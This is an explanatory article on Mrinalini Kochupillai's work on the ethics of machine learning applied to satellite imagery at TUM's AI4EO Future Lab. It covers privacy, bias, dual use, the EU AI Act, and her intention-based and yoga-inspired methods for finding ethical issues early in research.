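# Mrinalini Kochupillai on the ethics of AI for Earth observation

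## Satellite data, machine learning and the AI4EO Future Lab

Mrinalini Kochupillai is a legal scholar and ethicist who works on the ethics of applying artificial intelligence (AI) to satellite data. Earth observation (EO) is the collection of data about the Earth's surface, oceans and atmosphere from a distance, mainly by satellite. AI4EO is short for the use of AI, mostly machine learning, to analyse those data. In June 2020 Kochupillai became head of the ethics group at the AI4EO Future Lab, a publicly funded research centre at the Technical University of Munich (TUM). With the lab's director, Xiaoxiang Zhu, the remote-sensing scientist Hannes Taubenböck and others, she catalogued the ethical issues in AI4EO research and developed ways for scientists to find them while a project can still be changed.

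### How a satellite image becomes a policy map

A land-cover map records what lies on each patch of ground, such as forest, cropland, water or buildings. Making one starts with a satellite sensor. Passive sensors measure sunlight reflected by the ground, while active ones such as radar send out a signal and measure what comes back. Both produce a grid of pixels, each holding the measurements for one patch of ground. The smaller the patch, the finer the resolution.

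A satellite image is a grid of numbers, but a forestry ministry needs categories such as forest or lake, and for that somebody has to mark part of the images by hand. The category a person assigns to part of an image is its label. An experienced person can often choose the label from the image alone, but telling one crop from another may require a visit to the field. Researchers call the reference data they use to train or check a model "ground truth", and they often have to collect it on site. The work is expensive, as the German development ministry, the BMZ, points out in *How to democratize AI*.

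Researchers then train a model on the labelled part. The model predicts a label for each pixel or patch, and a training program compares the predictions with the labels that people supplied. Over many rounds, the program makes small adjustments to the model's internal numbers to reduce the error. Researchers keep some labelled places out of training to check the result. If the model does well there, they run it over the whole region, most of which nobody has visited or labelled, to produce the land-cover map. The ministry can then use the map to decide, for example, where to forbid clearing or send inspectors. Few people who use the map will ever look at the labels used to train the model.

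Much depends on those labels, and they are often worse than the phrase "ground truth" suggests. *Artificial intelligence to advance Earth observation* (Tuia, Schindler and colleagues, 2023), a survey with Kochupillai among its fourteen authors, describes the usual defects. Reference data may not match the image in position or scale, or may describe things the image doesn't show, such as land parcels. Field teams often collect scattered points without recording what surrounds them, which gives a model little from which to learn spatial patterns. Some important categories, such as an uncommon crop disease, rarely appear in the data, so a map can score well overall and still be wrong about the case a farmer or relief agency cares about.

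Newer methods need fewer labels. In self-supervised learning, researchers hide part of an image and train the model to fill it in, or train it to predict the season when the satellite took it. The supply of unlabelled images is practically unlimited, but people still have to choose the categories on the final map.

Researchers also combine satellite data with other sources, which is called data fusion. Specialists routinely combine optical images with radar, and Tuia and colleagues describe a widening range of additions, including photographs from the ground and social media posts. They cite work that combined satellite and Twitter signals to detect floods early. From August 2018, before the Future Lab existed, Zhu headed a research group on fusing remote sensing with social media data, according to Munich Aerospace's *IMONITOR*.

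### Why the ethical questions grew

Kochupillai (2021), in *Outline of a Novel Approach for Identifying Ethical Issues in Early Stages*, writes that Earth observation has used machine learning for decades, but that the academic literature on ethics in the field is scant. In her account, this gap had come to matter more because the resolution of the data was rising rapidly and researchers were fusing the data with newer sources to get better results faster and more cheaply. Kochupillai, Kahl and colleagues (2022), in *Earth Observation and Artificial Intelligence*, added a third reason, the growing number of uses that directly affect governance, policy and people's lives.

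A house is indistinguishable from its surroundings in satellite imagery at thirty metres per pixel, but at half a metre both the house and a car next to it are visible. Two remote-sensing professors, Ghamisi and Atkinson, warn in Lancaster University's *Leveraging AI and Earth observation for societal good* that fine imagery can reveal sensitive information. They suggest obscuring some data, licensing data for specific purposes and granting access only on request. Images are also more frequent. *Ensuring Responsible AI in Space and Earth Observation* (2025), a brief from the United Nations space office, UNOOSA, describes new groups of satellites that often return to the same location and radar that works through cloud, so that imagery now arrives in near real time. Although a single image of a yard reveals very little, a frequent series may show someone's routine.

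Fusing satellite images with other data can make them more personal. For example, a social media post from the same address may well put a name to a roof that is anonymous in the image.

Satellite monitoring also raises a problem of consent. Under the European Union's code of conduct on sharing agricultural data, farmers who share their data have a right to know about its uses and to take part in them. But satellites collect data about fields remotely, often without the farmer's knowledge, so the farmer never makes the decision to share that the code relies on. Tuia and colleagues see no ethical concern when the data merely serve to inform farmers, only when they feed into policies that harm individual farmers' rights. This seems too generous, because images gathered for crop advice can just as easily be used to check subsidy claims five years later, and the farmer has no more say in the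 second use than in the first.

### The Future Lab

The lab came out of a competition that Germany's Federal Ministry of Education and Research (BMBF) launched in March 2019 to bring leading scientists from around the world into German AI research. The Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence at the Technical University of Munich (TUM) describes the competition in *German government awards 5 million Euros to support artificial intelligence research*. An independent jury chose three of the fourteen proposals. The BMBF's *International Future Labs for Artificial Intelligence* describes the other two winners as a lab in Hannover for personalised medicine and one in Berlin for automated biology experiments. All three started in May 2020, each with up to five million euros over three years. TUM's *International AI4EO Future Lab* gives the lab's dates as 2020 to 2024.

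TUM led the lab, with the German Aerospace Center (DLR) as its close research partner. At the launch, Zhu was a TUM professor of signal processing in Earth observation and also headed a DLR department for EO data science. Her partners at TUM were the mathematician Massimo Fornasier, the remote-sensing specialist Richard Bamler, who also directed a DLR institute, and Christoph Lütge of the IEAI. The network had 27 researchers from 20 organisations in nine countries. DLR's *Artificial intelligence in earth observation* (2020) reports that the organisations were in the USA, Europe and China and that the network also included 70 junior scientists. The planned applications were models of urban growth, food supply and natural hazards.

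The phrase "Reasoning, Uncertainties, Ethics and Beyond" in the lab's full name lists its three themes. Work on reasoning, roughly, tries to get models to identify how the things in an image relate, as well as what they are. Work on uncertainty tries to quantify how much people should trust a given prediction. In the launch announcements, ethics mostly means privacy at ever higher resolution and the possible misuse of public data. The IEAI's *Artificial Intelligence for Earth Observation* adds fairness and data portability (people's ability to move their data from one service to another), and covers the use and distribution of data as well as their collection. Kochupillai's eventual list is much longer, with six categories of duty.

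Zhu also stated a competitive aim, to consolidate Germany's "pole position" in the field. This did not rule out careful work on ethics, but it meant Kochupillai would be raising awkward questions inside a project that had promised its funder a technical lead.

### From patents and seeds to satellites

Kochupillai took her first law degree in Bhopal in 2003 and a master's in intellectual property in New Hampshire in 2006, and wrote her doctorate at the Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich. According to the IEAI, by 2020 she had spent more than fifteen years working on business and patent law, business ethics, sustainable innovation in farming and plant variety protection (breeders' rights over new crop varieties). She had worked at the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition and at TUM's chair of business ethics. In 2019 she led an international team that wrote a position paper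 for the Indian government on how blockchain (a shared digital ledger that is hard to alter) and AI might help reward innovation in the seed sector while protecting crop diversity.

That work introduced her to AI. She joined the lab as its first guest professor, and her Technical University of Munich staff page, *Guest Prof. Dr. Mrinalini Kochupillai*, lists her as core scientist and ethics group lead from June 2020. She has since moved to Finland as professor of sustainability and business law at Hanken School of Economics. The school's announcement, *Mrinalini Kochupillai joins Hanken as new professor of commercial law*, dates her inaugural lecture to 26 February 2026. Her main project there returns to her earlier subject of seeds. With a starting grant from the European Research Council, she is building ReSeed, a blockchain-based system for passing on farmers' traditional seeds and know-how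 so that the farmers get credit and a fair return. Hanken dates the project from October 2025 to September 2030. She still wants to teach Earth observation, among other subjects.

### What she found on arrival

Kochupillai says in an undated interview, published by the BMBF as *Ancient wisdom, new knowledge*, that she began by talking to members of Zhu's team and then to researchers from other labs to learn what they did and where their methods reached their limits. She found real interest in ethics, but most colleagues, including some very experienced ones, "had no idea how or even why they should consider ethical issues", particularly in basic research.

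Basic researchers would understandably be the most puzzled, since someone improving a method for classifying pixels has no particular user or village in mind. Kochupillai partly agrees, saying that ethical issues become more specific as the application becomes more concrete, but she also insists that researchers must identify them early. These claims are in tension because a project is easiest to change when its consequences are vaguest, and much of her later method is meant to address this. The Future Lab, however, had set out to support the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals, so in her view its work was no longer neutral about applications. She could ask where the data came from, who labelled them and how, where the lab stored them and who had access. One of her examples is trying to identify a building's function from space.

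Another obstacle, she says, is that most AI4EO papers barely discuss ethics, and some researchers fear that including it could get their work rejected. She wants journals to demand papers with a major focus on ethics, and institute directors to make the subject a priority. This may be a harder problem than ignorance, because a course can teach scientists to spot ethical issues but will not change what they expect from reviewers.

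Her account is one person's impression from conversations, without numbers, and as the lab's newly arrived head of ethics she was not a neutral judge of whether it needed ethics. Some other evidence supports it, though most of that is also hers. In her April 2023 talk *An Approach Based in Eastern Philosophy to Identify Ethical Issues*, Kochupillai reports that recent research and her own surveys suggest that AI ethics guidelines are not practically useful for many researchers. Tuia and colleagues write that such guidelines may often seem vague or too high-level to EO scientists. Kochupillai probably drafted that sentence, but the paper has thirteen other authors, most of them from technical fields. The lab also ran a project on how AI4EO researchers perceive AI ethics, in which the IEAI researcher Auxane Boch worked with Kochupillai.

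### The main texts, 2021 to 2025

- 2021, sole author: the conference outline by Kochupillai, four pages on finding ethical issues in the early stages of research.
- 2022, joint with Matthias Kahl, Michael Schmitt, Taubenböck and Zhu: the survey article by Kochupillai and colleagues, 35 pages, with examples of the main issues, a flowchart for scientists and illustrations from four research fields.
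- 2023, joint: Kochupillai and Taubenböck, in *Conducting Ethically Mindful Earth Observation Research*, on the ethics of mapping slums and how to reframe that research.
- 2024: *Ethics in data-centric AI for geosciences* (2024), on the ethical concerns that come with the hunt for more and better data.
- September 2025, joint with Mark Lindsay and Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem: Cleverley, Kochupillai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Ethics Recommendations for the Geoscience Community*, eight recommendations for a task group of the International Union of Geological Sciences.
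- November 2025, sole author: Kochupillai (2025), in *Earth "Observation" and the Anthropocene*, a book chapter that uses yoga philosophy to ask how observers shape what they see.

According to the interview, the first outcome of her work was a tutorial written with four AI4EO researchers. This is almost certainly the 2022 article, which has four co-authors.

Data-centric machine learning, the term in the 2024 paper's title, means working on the data as well as on the design of the model. *Better, Not Just More* (Roscher, Rußwurm and colleagues, 2023) makes the technical case for it. It argues that researchers have developed most geospatial models solely on benchmark datasets with little relevance to the real world, and that the performance of many methods on those datasets has stopped improving. More diverse data should make models more reliable across regions. The 2024 paper is about the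 risks of collecting that data. A project meant to correct a bias against poorly mapped places may lead to closer surveillance of the people who live there.

The 2022 article has 59 citations on Hanken's research portal, while each of the three conference papers has fewer than ten. Paul Cleverley of Robert Gordon University in Aberdeen cited it as the existing ethics framework for Earth observation when he could find none for geology. He later wrote the 2025 recommendations with Kochupillai, and Cleverley and Kochupillai (2026) summarised them in an abstract for that year's European Geosciences Union meeting.

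## Six ethical duties for research with satellite data

In their 2022 article, Kochupillai and colleagues sorted the obligations of AI4EO researchers into six ethical duties, a list that Tuia and colleagues reproduce. They started from a review in which Anna Jobin and colleagues grouped the principles in published AI ethics guidelines under eleven headings, and combined it with four other sources. Some of the most common headings in Jobin's review, such as privacy and responsibility, keep their names, while transparency became part of honesty. Avoiding harm has no heading of its own, perhaps because the team also matched the duties with ethical consequences.

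| Duty | What it includes | How a project could breach it |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Not stigmatising people; the autonomy of persons and communities; self-determination, including national sovereignty; clear rules on data ownership and licensing | A team publishes the exact outline of a refugee camp, and an armed group uses it |
| Honesty | Transparency; explainability (being able to say why a model gave an answer); accurate data; keeping test data apart from training data | A team tests a crop model on the fields it trained on and reports an accuracy the model won't reach elsewhere |
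| Integrity | Technical robustness; measuring uncertainty and reporting limits; safety and security, including national security | A relief agency receives a flood map with no sign of where the model was unsure |
| Fairness | Unbiased, diverse data; non-discrimination; sensitivity to local culture; democratic standards for labels | A model trained on industrial logging flags traditional forest farming as a crime |
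| Responsibility | Human oversight; a duty of care to understand conditions on the ground; accountability; social security and cohesion | A government electrifies the villages that a model ranks as cheapest, and nobody checks which need power most |
| Sustainability | Scientific, social and cultural sustainability; environmental sustainability | Researchers abroad map a region's land use without involving anyone who lives there |

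The logging and electrification cases come from Cleverley and colleagues. In this list, honesty is mostly about what researchers disclose and integrity is mostly about whether the system works reliably in use, though the two words mean nearly the same thing in ordinary English.

### Privacy for groups and countries

Data-protection laws mostly protect identifiable individuals, but Kochupillai and colleagues also count harms to groups. If a map marks a district as a slum, a lender can use that against everyone who lives there, even though the map doesn't identify any of them.

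The OECD's *Expanding access to satellite earth observation data* (2026) supports the wider definition. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, accepts that high-resolution imagery can reveal a person's movements or a fenced yard, but it considers harm to groups the bigger problem because there are usually cheaper ways to track one person. Images can expose a refugee camp, for example. They can also give the buyer an advantage in a land sale if only the buyer has satellite data on water levels.

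National sovereignty fits less naturally under this duty. Roughly, a country, like a person, should have some say in what outsiders record about it. Korea, for instance, bans exports of government map data. But governments and their citizens often want different things from satellite imagery. The OECD notes that it can reveal mass graves and the unlawful exploitation of Indigenous land. A government that wants to hide these can invoke sovereignty, while the community on that land may badly want the images published. Both claims fall under the same duty, so the researcher has to decide whose privacy counts.

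### Working out where someone took a photograph

Fusing satellite images with photographs raises the risk to individuals, because software can now often be used to find where somebody took a picture. Lindenberger, Sarlin and colleagues built one such system in *Scaling Image Geo-Localization to Continent Level* (2025). They divided much of western Europe into small cells and gave each cell a numerical summary based on both street-level photographs and an aerial or satellite image. To locate a new photograph, the system converts it into the same kind of summary and picks the cell with the closest match.

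It placed more than 68% of test photographs within 200 metres. In a comparison covering Belgium, Germany and the Netherlands, the standard version reached 60%, compared with 47% for a version that used only street-level images. The aerial images helped most where street photographs were scarce. The test and training pictures came from Google Street View, so an ordinary snapshot would probably be harder to locate.

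General-purpose AI models can also locate photographs, without a purpose-built database. Grainge, Waheed and colleagues (2025) tested 25 of them in *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models*. The best, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, placed 61% of photographs resembling social media posts within one kilometre. About 85% of those photographs contained text, which is often a strong clue. On street views from around the world, it placed only 11.6% within 100 kilometres. These models are now more than a year old, and newer ones are probably better.

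Suppose someone hiding from a stalker posts a picture of their new street. Software narrows the location to a block, and a satellite image with half-metre resolution shows which house has the shed and two trees in the picture. The satellite operator published nothing about this person. A researcher can't easily judge this kind of risk before releasing a dataset, because the harm depends on what other data people can combine with it, including data that don't exist yet.

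Researchers can make the locations they publish less precise. The Demographic and Health Surveys, which interview households in low- and middle-income countries, shift the published position of each group of households by up to two kilometres in urban areas and five in rural ones. This works for survey results but much less well for images, because anyone can try to match a picture of a village to public satellite maps.

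### Dual use

A dual-use technology has both civilian and military uses. Dual use falls under the duty of integrity, where security includes protecting national security by disclosing sensitive data selectively. The OECD points out that satellites used to track illegal fishing can often also detect troop movements. In February 2022 the American company Maxar released images of Russian forces massing on Ukraine's borders.

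Selective disclosure works best when the researcher holds the only copy. By 2024 private operators had 270 Earth-observation satellites in orbit and governments had 202, and some private operators will photograph a place for anyone who pays. In response, the US government changed its rules in 2020, and how strictly it regulates a private satellite system now depends on what foreign competitors can already do. A researcher could likewise decide which images to withhold by considering what others can already obtain, but this works less well for models. If a researcher publishes a model for finding small boats in radar images, others can use it on any coast, including to find boats that carry refugees, and withholding the training images does little to prevent this.

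Treating the problem as one of national security also leaves out the harm a government might do with the maps. Cleverley and colleagues address this more directly, warning that research in machine vision increasingly produces models suited to mass surveillance and that obscure language often conceals this. They want scientists to consider and disclose what their work is for.

### How bias gets in

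Specialists usually classify bias by the stage at which it enters a project. A model that estimates poverty from satellite images can have historical bias if it was trained on images of conditions that have since changed, such as those taken before a town's factory closed. Representation bias comes from sampling some places too little. UNOOSA warns that models trained mainly on data from the Global North can misread conditions elsewhere. Measurement bias comes from using too simple a measure, such as an income threshold for poverty that ignores housing and sanitation.

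Aggregation bias arises when one model covers both cities and villages, although poverty looks different in each. Evaluation bias arises when the test places are also unrepresentative, so nobody notices the errors. Deployment bias comes last, when an aid agency uses the map for something it can't support, such as picking out individual households.

More data will fix only some of these. In the logging case, which Cleverley and colleagues present as hypothetical, an Indigenous community clears small patches of forest, farms them, then leaves them to regrow for a long time. The system, trained on industrial deforestation, flags the clearings as illegal. The government restricts the community's access to its land, and the community can no longer pass on its knowledge of how to manage the forest. More images of clearings wouldn't help if the people labelling them had only two categories, intact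 forest and illegal logging, because somebody has to know that a third exists. This is a good reason for the fairness duty to cover how people set labelling standards as well as how diverse the data are.

### More representative data, more exposed people

The 2024 paper *Ethics in data-centric AI for geosciences* describes a tension between fairness and privacy. Its subtitle calls data-centric AI "a double-edged sword". The examples range from small projects to Digital Twin Earth, an effort to build a detailed digital replica of the planet.

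The conflict is easiest to see in a poorly mapped settlement. A model trained elsewhere undercounts the houses, so the settlement gets too little aid after a flood. To correct the model, researchers need photographs, boundaries and labels from the settlement. Better data is also more useful to a landlord or official who wants to evict the residents.

Cleverley and colleagues suggest that international agencies pay for responsible data collection in neglected regions, with protection for privacy and data sovereignty. They also recommend the CARE principles for Indigenous data (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics). Authority to control probably matters most here, because it lets a community accept a better flood map and refuse other uses of the same data. The community can also refuse all uses, but then the model stays less accurate there. That seems acceptable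 if the researchers report the gap and nobody treats the map as complete.

### Farm data and the EU AI Act

The EU's farm-data code depends on farmers choosing to share, so it offers little protection once an agency uses images intended for crop advice to check subsidy claims. An insurer could also use the same crop maps to set premiums. Cleverley and colleagues write that satellite-based risk assessment may lower premiums overall, but that small farmers with little digital or financial history and farmers who use few chemicals may lose out. If the insurer relies only on past images, it will also overlook a farmer's recent switch to better methods.

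Tuia and colleagues wrote when the EU AI Act was still a proposal, and they expected that it might class regulatory uses of farm data as high-risk. The Act is now law, but its duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that a new regulation has delayed them by 16 months for stand-alone systems, to 2 December 2027. The duties, which include risk management, data governance and human oversight, are unchanged. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives 2028 as the year the whole Act takes effect. The legal scholar Raposo thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), Raposo calls the changes mostly cosmetic and says the EU has only given itself more time.

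Even then, many farmers may get little from it. The Act lists eight areas of high-risk use, and farming isn't one of them. Subsidy checks might come under public benefits, but that heading covers "essential" assistance, and it is unclear whether a farm payment qualifies. The insurance heading covers only life and health policies, not crop insurance.

Article 2 of the Act also exempts AI systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. A university that builds a model to map crops for a paper therefore has no duties under the Act for that model. The exemption ends once an agency uses the model to check claims, but by then the researchers have chosen the labels, the categories and the region. The ethical duties matter most while researchers are making these choices, because few legal duties apply at that stage.

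### "Colonialist science"

The list includes preventing "colonialist science" under sustainability. Tuia and colleagues explain that scientists who study a place remotely can come to believe they understand it without ever having visited. Policies based on such work can cause local people to lose their land rights, occupations or livelihoods.

Collecting ground truth doesn't fully answer the charge, because a field team can record that a plot is fallow without learning that a family has the right to graze goats on it every spring. Tuia and colleagues therefore want researchers to study the social, economic and political setting as well. Cleverley and colleagues go further, calling for public consultation before anyone deploys an AI system linked to land use or essential services, and for legal recourse and compensation for the communities it affects.

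The charge is a fair warning, but distance also has advantages. Outsiders with satellite images can document abuses in places where local researchers would be arrested for trying. A scientist from the capital may also know as little about a remote valley as one from Munich. The wrong seems to be making decisions about people without involving them, which researchers can do from any distance.

Suchith Anand, a member of the ethics subgroup at the intergovernmental Group on Earth Observations, raises a related concern that more fieldwork would not address. In *Earth Observation data colonialism and its impact for humanity*, he worries that a few large companies could monopolise the platforms that hold satellite data, leaving farmers and poorer countries at a disadvantage.

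### When the duties overlap or conflict

The six duties overlap a good deal. Stigmatising a neighbourhood is a breach of privacy, but it often happens through careless labelling, which is a breach of fairness. Cleverley and colleagues use the electrification case to argue for transparency, which would place it under honesty, but the more serious problem is that the model doesn't account for need. The overlap does little harm in a checklist, because a scientist who misses a problem under one duty may catch it under another. It would matter more if a review board scored each duty.

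Conflicts between duties are harder to resolve because the list doesn't rank them. Tuia and colleagues, discussing a similar set of principles from Germany's Data Ethics Commission, write that balancing them requires case-by-case attention. This is true, but it gives little guidance to a scientist when a journal asks for the training data behind a map of refugee camps. Releasing the data would serve honesty by letting others check the work, but it could compromise privacy.

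A sensible first step is to look for a release that serves both duties. The scientist could publish the code and a coarse map, and let reviewers examine the exact coordinates in confidence. If that isn't possible, withholding the data seems better, because the scientist can release them later but can't recall them once they are public. Reversibility won't always favour caution, however, since delaying a flood map by even a week may do irreversible harm. Kochupillai's intention-based approach, which checks each research step against well-considered aims, is partly a response to the limits of judging by duties alone.

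### The 2025 recommendations

The geoscience recommendations that Kochupillai co-wrote in 2025 have eight themes instead of six duties. Responsibility, transparency, fairness and integrity remain. Consent and community participation now have their own headings, as do environmental protection and geopolitics. In Earth observation, participation will probably have to serve much of the purpose of consent, since nobody can ask everyone in a satellite image for permission.

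Cleverley and colleagues also offer part of the ranking that the earlier list lacks by putting human rights, liberties and the environment ahead of efficiency. They want scientists to release the actual training data behind a model, with exceptions for privacy, safety, intellectual property and Indigenous sovereignty. These exceptions would let the scientist with the refugee-camp map refuse the journal's request.

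They describe both environmental harms and benefits. Data centres use about 1.5% of the world's electricity. But AI applied to satellite images could cut the warming from aircraft contrails by 54%, according to a Google figure they cite. They calculate that this could reduce global warming by about 0.75% if the saving held across all of aviation.

The larger change is in the ethical theory. The 2025 paper uses virtue ethics, which starts from a person's character, and asks, "What would a good and wise geoscientist do?" It acknowledges the criticism that virtue ethics is hard to apply, and responds with model behaviours, worked scenarios and questions for self-examination. One question is whether scientists get explicit consent from communities before uploading shared data to an AI system. A team could find that it doesn't and change its practice. Another question, "Am I acting with integrity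 using geoscience AI for good not harm?", is less useful because hardly anyone would answer no.

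## Finding ethical issues at the start of a project

At the start of a project, there may be only an idea and a source of images to examine. Tuia and colleagues, in a chapter that Kochupillai led, argue that the two dominant Western approaches to ethics may then be impractical. In duty-based ethics, an act is right if it fulfils the actor's obligations, but scientists may not be fully aware of theirs. In consequence-based ethics, whether an act is right depends on its results, which scientists often can't predict. A team starting work on detecting small buildings may not know whether a relief agency or a tax office will use the model.

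In her April 2023 talk, Kochupillai attributed some of this to fast-changing technology and uncertainty in the methods. She also blamed an "almost blind focus on innovation as an end in itself". Scientists can't do much about the uncertainty, but they can at least ask what the innovation is for.

### Checking each step against an intention

Kochupillai's proposal, which goes back to her 2021 *Outline of a Novel Approach for Identifying Ethical Issues in Early Stages*, starts from scientists' aims, which they can know at the outset. As Tuia and colleagues describe it, the team examines the ethics of the individual researcher's intentions and those of the project or programme as a whole. It then asks whether each research step matches those intentions. If a step doesn't, the team can change it, or go back and change the research question.

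How useful the intention is depends largely on how well the team thinks it through. If the aim is to help a city decide which buildings to strengthen before an earthquake, the team can ask whether a given label or dataset helps with that. Trying to beat the best score on a benchmark is harmless, but much less useful as a guide, because almost any step that raises the score would fit that aim.

The approach still requires prediction. To say whether a label helps the city, the team has to guess how planners will use it. Kochupillai concedes in the BMBF interview, which the IEAI dates to October 2022, that preparing for future consequences is "a bit like looking into a crystal ball". But guessing what one step will do for one purpose is easier than forecasting everything that might follow from the research. The team also still needs duties as a standard for judging the intention itself. The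 approach therefore seems most useful alongside the six duties, as a way of deciding where to look first.

### Skanda, the questionnaire and the flowchart

In the 2023 talk, Kochupillai presented a step-by-step process and a questionnaire, with a concrete example from AI4EO. Researchers are meant to use the process and questionnaire early on to find major ethical issues and ethical opportunities, which are chances to design research so that it does good. The talk combined Eastern and Western philosophy, and Kochupillai developed her approach through the imagery of Skanda, a mythological figure in Hindu and Tibetan Buddhist thought. She grew up with yoga and Ayurveda, India's traditional medicine, and says in the interview that she always tries to combine the ancient with the new.

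The Skanda questionnaire is for the early stages of a project, while the flowchart in the 2022 article is for finding ethical issues in ongoing research. Kochupillai and colleagues offer the flowchart to scientists as a "first road map". They also hoped the article would get AI4EO scientists and ethicists talking regularly.

### Following the data

Kochupillai asks about the type of data and the methods of analysis, as well as the source, labelling and storage of the data and who has access to it. She says in the BMBF interview that each of these can raise further questions. At the time, she and her team were developing a diagram-like tool for tracing the life cycle of the data in a typical AI4EO application.

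Kochupillai gives the example of determining a building's function from space but doesn't work through it. Suppose a team wants to tell homes from schools, shops and places of worship so that a city can plan for earthquakes.

| Aspect of the data | What the team might ask |
|---|---|
| Type and source | Are satellite images enough, or does the team also need street photographs, which may show people? |
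| Labelling | Who decides that a building is a shop if a family also sleeps there? |
| Storage | Does the team need to keep a label for every building once it has totals for each block? |
| Access | Can landlords or the police get the map, or only the planners? |
| Methods of analysis | Does the model make more mistakes in informal districts, and will the planners know? |

The stated intention helps to answer these questions. Planners need to know roughly how many people are in a building and when. They may need to know that a hall fills up every Friday, but not which religion uses it. A label for mosques would add little to the earthquake plan and could be very useful to someone who wanted to harass worshippers, so the team could replace it with "assembly hall". A team using a privacy checklist might also suspect the label, but the intention shows which details it can leave out without weakening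 the plan much. Under a similar rule in European data-protection law, organisations may collect personal data only as far as a stated purpose requires. Kochupillai's approach could extend that limit to data about buildings and groups.

The same check can also reveal an opportunity. If the project aims to protect people in an earthquake, the team might add a category for schools with open ground nearby, where residents could gather afterwards.

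### When the problem lies with the observer

Checking steps against an intention won't help much if the intention itself reflects a narrow view of the problem. In her 2025 chapter, Kochupillai addresses this by drawing on the Bhagavad Gita and Patanjali's Yoga Sutras, two classical Indian texts, to describe how observers' ethical disposition, mental conditioning and limited knowledge shape what they perceive. This differs from the observer effect in physics, where measuring something changes it. She argues that the way Earth observation scientists frame questions, select data and interpret results has serious consequences for ethics and policy.

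With the building map, for example, scientists who grew up in cities with separate housing and shopping districts may never think to include a category for buildings with both homes and shops. An accuracy test wouldn't reveal the missing category, because the same scientists would have chosen the categories for the test labels.

Kochupillai's remedy is self-awareness and disciplined practice, particularly yoga's eightfold path, which runs from ethical restraint through posture and breathing to meditation. She also recommends discernment (*viveka*), detachment (*vairagya*) and ethics in action (*karma yoga*). Detachment may be the most practical of these in a laboratory, because a scientist attached to a method tends to look for problems that suit it.

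Her account of the problem is more convincing than her solution. The chapter also draws on quantum mechanics, but a measurement that disturbs a particle has little in common with an upbringing that influences a choice of labels. Its two case studies, on farm weeds and small-scale mining, illustrate what a narrow framing leaves out, but they don't test whether people who practise yoga notice more. Asking a colleague from a city where families live above their shops would probably reveal the missing building category faster than self-examination would.

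### Evidence that scientists need help

Kochupillai's surveys on AI ethics guidelines are hard to evaluate because her summary of the 2023 talk leaves out the questions and the number of people she asked.

Payne and Donovan (2025) provide better evidence in *The ethics of using satellite data to monitor and publish research*. They interviewed 13 people in the UK who had used satellite data to study geohazards such as earthquakes, volcanoes and sinking ground. They also held three focus groups, with a total of 22 people, at the June 2023 meeting of COMET, a British research network on earthquakes and volcanoes. The interviews ran from May 2023 to February 2024, and the early ones shaped the questions for the focus groups.

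Participants strongly wanted to reduce the harm from disasters, but Payne and Donovan found that academics in particular misunderstood the purpose of research ethics. They thought mainly about personal privacy and image resolution, and much less about the risks of their own aims and methods. Some reasoned that the work needed no ethical review if the pixels were too coarse to show a person. None of those who could see people or their effects in the data reported masking any of it before publication.

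One participant described a colleague who had found strain building up on a fault two years before it ruptured in an earthquake that killed thousands. The colleague "felt incredibly bad" about not communicating the findings better, and later worked on disaster response for the UN. This ethical issue did not depend on image resolution. If the aim was to reduce deaths, an early check might have shown that publishing a paper was not enough and somebody had to take the result to the people responsible for the region.

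The study is small and covers only one country and one field, and its interviews are about satellite data in general, not AI. Payne and Donovan also acknowledge that they belong to the community they studied. Even so, the study is good evidence that some scientists need a prompt to think about ethics early. It doesn't show that Kochupillai's method is the right prompt, and there appears to be no published test of whether her method finds more issues than an ordinary checklist.

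### Good intentions and harm

The interviews also show a risk in any method that starts from intentions. The participant most opposed to ethical review argued that the benefit to people was the main point and that no other criterion should interfere with it. Another said that a scientist studying volcanic gas who accidentally captured people in a sharp image would have no ethical problem, because the people were not the subject of the research. Both treated a good or innocent aim as a reason to stop looking for ethical issues. But well-meant work can do damage, and Cleverley and colleagues, including Kochupillai, write that "Harms are harms, intentional or not". In the Azores, according to one participant, house prices suddenly fell after a hazard map was published.

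Kochupillai can reasonably reply that her approach tests the steps as well as the aim. Tuia and colleagues want human oversight to include the place where people will use a system, partly to ensure that the research achieves its purpose there. The opponent of review would therefore have to show that publishing helps the people at risk.

This reply is weaker in the volcanic-gas case, because the sharp image serves the project's aim and the people in it are a by-product. If the team checked the image only against its intentions, it would probably approve it, so it also needs to ask what else the data reveal and who could use that information. The duty of privacy raises this question, which is a good reason to keep the list of duties at hand.

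### Who checks the answers?

A researcher who fills in a questionnaire about their own project has an incentive to find nothing serious, and even a conscientious one may not know enough to recognise the problems. Payne and Donovan spoke to someone at a government organisation that expects researchers, as part of its ethics process, to understand whether their work is good or bad. Asked if they understood this well enough, the participant said "probably not" in some cases, especially outside Western societies, and wanted local contacts who could advise.

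Kochupillai's later work with others partly answers this objection. Cleverley and colleagues want an ethical impact and risk assessment for every AI study or deployment in the geosciences, to inform decisions about whether to start, launch or stop it. They want teams to publish these assessments where possible, and propose a standing body of volunteers, including lawyers and social scientists, to give independent advice on major projects. *Towards Impactful Applications of AI4EO in the Global South* (2023), which Kochupillai co-wrote, proposes a framework that starts from the needs and experience of local communities, decision-makers and specialists. Their involvement matters because a committee in Munich could easily miss the same problems as the team it was checking.

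Payne and Donovan suggest a light-touch ethical review while researchers are still designing the project. About two-thirds of their interviewees had mixed views on reviewing this kind of satellite research, and some disliked the extra paperwork. One interviewee who already had to complete such paperwork found it "quite tedious" but wanted it simplified rather than abolished. As a sensible compromise, the team could answer Kochupillai's questions and have one outsider who knows the region read the answers before work begins.

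### Does the philosophy travel?

A radar engineer with no connection to India may see little reason to consult Skanda. Another difficulty is that, on Kochupillai's own account of ethics, two teams could fill in the same questionnaire for the same project and find different issues. The University of Oxford's *Ethics in AI and Earth Observation* (2024) summarises a talk that OxTalks (2024) lists under her name. According to the summary, some ethical principles are universal, but outcomes can differ greatly depending on who applies them and how. She takes this as a reason to develop several approaches.

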